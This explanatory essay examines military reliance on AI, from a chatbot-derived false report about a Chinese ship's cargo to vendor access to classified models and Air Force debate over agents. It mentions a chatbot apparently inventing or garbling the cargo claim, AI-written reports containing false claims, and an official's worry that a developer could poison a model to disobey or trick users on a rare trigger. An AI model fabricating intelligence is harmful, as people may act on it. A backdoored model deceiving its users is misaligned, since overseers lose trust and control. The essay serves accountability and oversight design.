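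The public accounts omit much of what a maintainer would need, including the chatbot's name and version, the prompt and the contents of the manifest. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented a cargo, misread a real item that has both civilian and nuclear uses, or combined true statements about two different ships. The analyst may also have asked a leading question. Each of these problems would need a different fix, which for a leading question would be user training.

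It is also unclear how the error surfaced. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but this seems to be a misreading. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that officials "dug deeper" into a report that the analyst had written. Neither version explains what made them look. The reason matters because the military can rely on a check that is required before any boarding, but not on one officer happening to be suspicious.

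Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though outsiders do not know what contrary evidence the analyst had or ignored. The term does not fit the report's readers well, because they apparently did not know that a machine had produced the conclusion. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, as officers on the *Vincennes* trusted the label a colleague had put on the airliner. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that a language model's prose "washes away signals about who the author is", which readers use to judge a text. Using AI to format the report would have had much the same effect, making a guess look like finished intelligence.

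Officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, which is a reason to keep such checks. But they found it only just before the planned operation, and one success doesn't show how often checks catch such errors. They might never have rechecked a false report about an ordinary cargo.

As a better and earlier safeguard, the report could have stated that its central claim came from a chatbot and listed the documents behind that claim, so that a second analyst could read the manifest. According to Schuler's summary of CNN, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, but readers can't trace a conclusion if the report leaves out how its author reached it.

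### Who may inspect or change a classified model

A vendor investigating the answer about the ship would first want to see the conversation, but on a classified network the government decides who sees it. The vendor supplies a model, a company such as Palantir connects it to the data, and officials approve the combination for use. Cleared company staff may help, but the former official who spoke to Defense One guessed there might be only one or two on site, if any.

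Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on these networks, and it powered Maven's language tools. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. According to Defense One, company officials learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the raid on Venezuela on 3 January 2026. One official said the main worry was that Anthropic had never validated the model for compiling target lists. A company can't test for a use it doesn't know about, and it won't learn of failures unless the customer reports them.

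Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, raised the opposite worry in March, saying that "a rogue developer" could "poison the model" so that it disobeyed or tricked its users. An update can change every user's answers, and testers may miss a fault that only a rare phrase triggers. Vendor staff who read users' prompts would also see military plans.

These concerns became part of a wider dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. CSIS explains that Anthropic rejected contract language allowing "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

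Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional because it was retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

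The argument about influence concerns what a vendor could do, whether or not it has done it. It is hard to confine to one company, because any developer that can repair a model can also alter it. The Pentagon has tried to reduce its dependence by adding suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). With several models available, it can drop one it distrusts. But analysts then have to learn a new model's mistakes, as they do after an update, and many of the recorded corrections will no longer apply.

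The two worries conflict less if the government separates the right to examine a failure from the right to change the model in use. Cleared engineers could study selected conversations on government premises without taking anything away. They would then propose a new version, which officials would test on past failures before release, keeping the old version in reserve. This would be slower than an ordinary commercial update, would need far more than one or two people, and would not rule out hidden sabotage. But it would let the company learn that its model had misidentified a ship's cargo, which a ban on all vendor access would prevent.

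### Products that no analyst handles

In the ship case, at least one person handled the chatbot's output before it reached the report's readers. But Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that the agency had begun to issue some intelligence products without any human handling.

This can be reasonable for a repetitive product such as a daily count of ships in a harbour, especially if nobody would count them otherwise. But it removes an important source of feedback. An analyst who drafts a count may notice that the model has included a pier, while a distant reader sees only the total. The agency would need to audit a sample instead. If it issued 1,000 such products a day and 2 per cent were wrong, a reviewer who checked 50 at random each day would find one error a day on average and none on about 36 per cent of days. The chance of finding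 no errors in five days would be below 1 per cent.

If no person has reviewed a machine-written report, a clear label can at least show readers where it came from. Readers of the ship report had no such warning. The label is also useful to other software. If a chatbot repeats a claim from an earlier machine-written report, an analyst may count the two reports as separate sources when there is only one. Because chatbots can reuse earlier reports, withdrawing a false one has to include removing it from every collection they search. Otherwise, the false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo could appear again in a later answer.

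The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Pentagon checks their accuracy. It also describes how the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI after researchers found false claims and other AI-generated errors in its case studies. Outside researchers could check KPMG's examples because the report was public, but few people could do the same for a classified document.

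### The Air Force's debate about agents

A chatbot answers a question, but an agent can carry out a series of steps, such as searching several databases, drafting a report and sending it. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents. Comfort alone is a poor goal, since the analyst who reported the Chinese ship was presumably comfortable with the chatbot. Permissions matter more, because they determine what an agent can do before somebody notices a mistake.

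Some people want to hand a lot over to AI. "Let the AI do it," Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus described a system in which people would at first take part in each decision and later only start the process (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt was talking about drone swarms that leave a crew only seconds to respond. Handing over staff work can seldom be justified by that kind of time pressure, since an analyst can usually spend an hour reading a ship's manifest before anyone has to act.

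Major General Luke Cropsey, who has run the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, prefers narrow uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators can second-guess a system if they still have a good idea of what the result should look like. The service's Doctrine Note 25-1 similarly calls for human judgement in some high-risk processes, according to ExecutiveGov. But narrow tasks are often those where people need the least help. An agent is most tempting when there are too many documents for anyone to read, and then nobody has much idea what the answer should be.

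Paperwork may be a sensible first use for agents. In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a discussion among Air Force officers, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said he wanted agents to deliver the right data to the people who run acquisition programmes. Those people often know their own budgets and schedules, so they could catch and report many errors. For intelligence, a cautious commander might let an agent search and draft but have a person send the report. That rule would not have stopped the report on the Chinese ship, in which a human analyst was involved, so the person who sends a report also has to open the sources.
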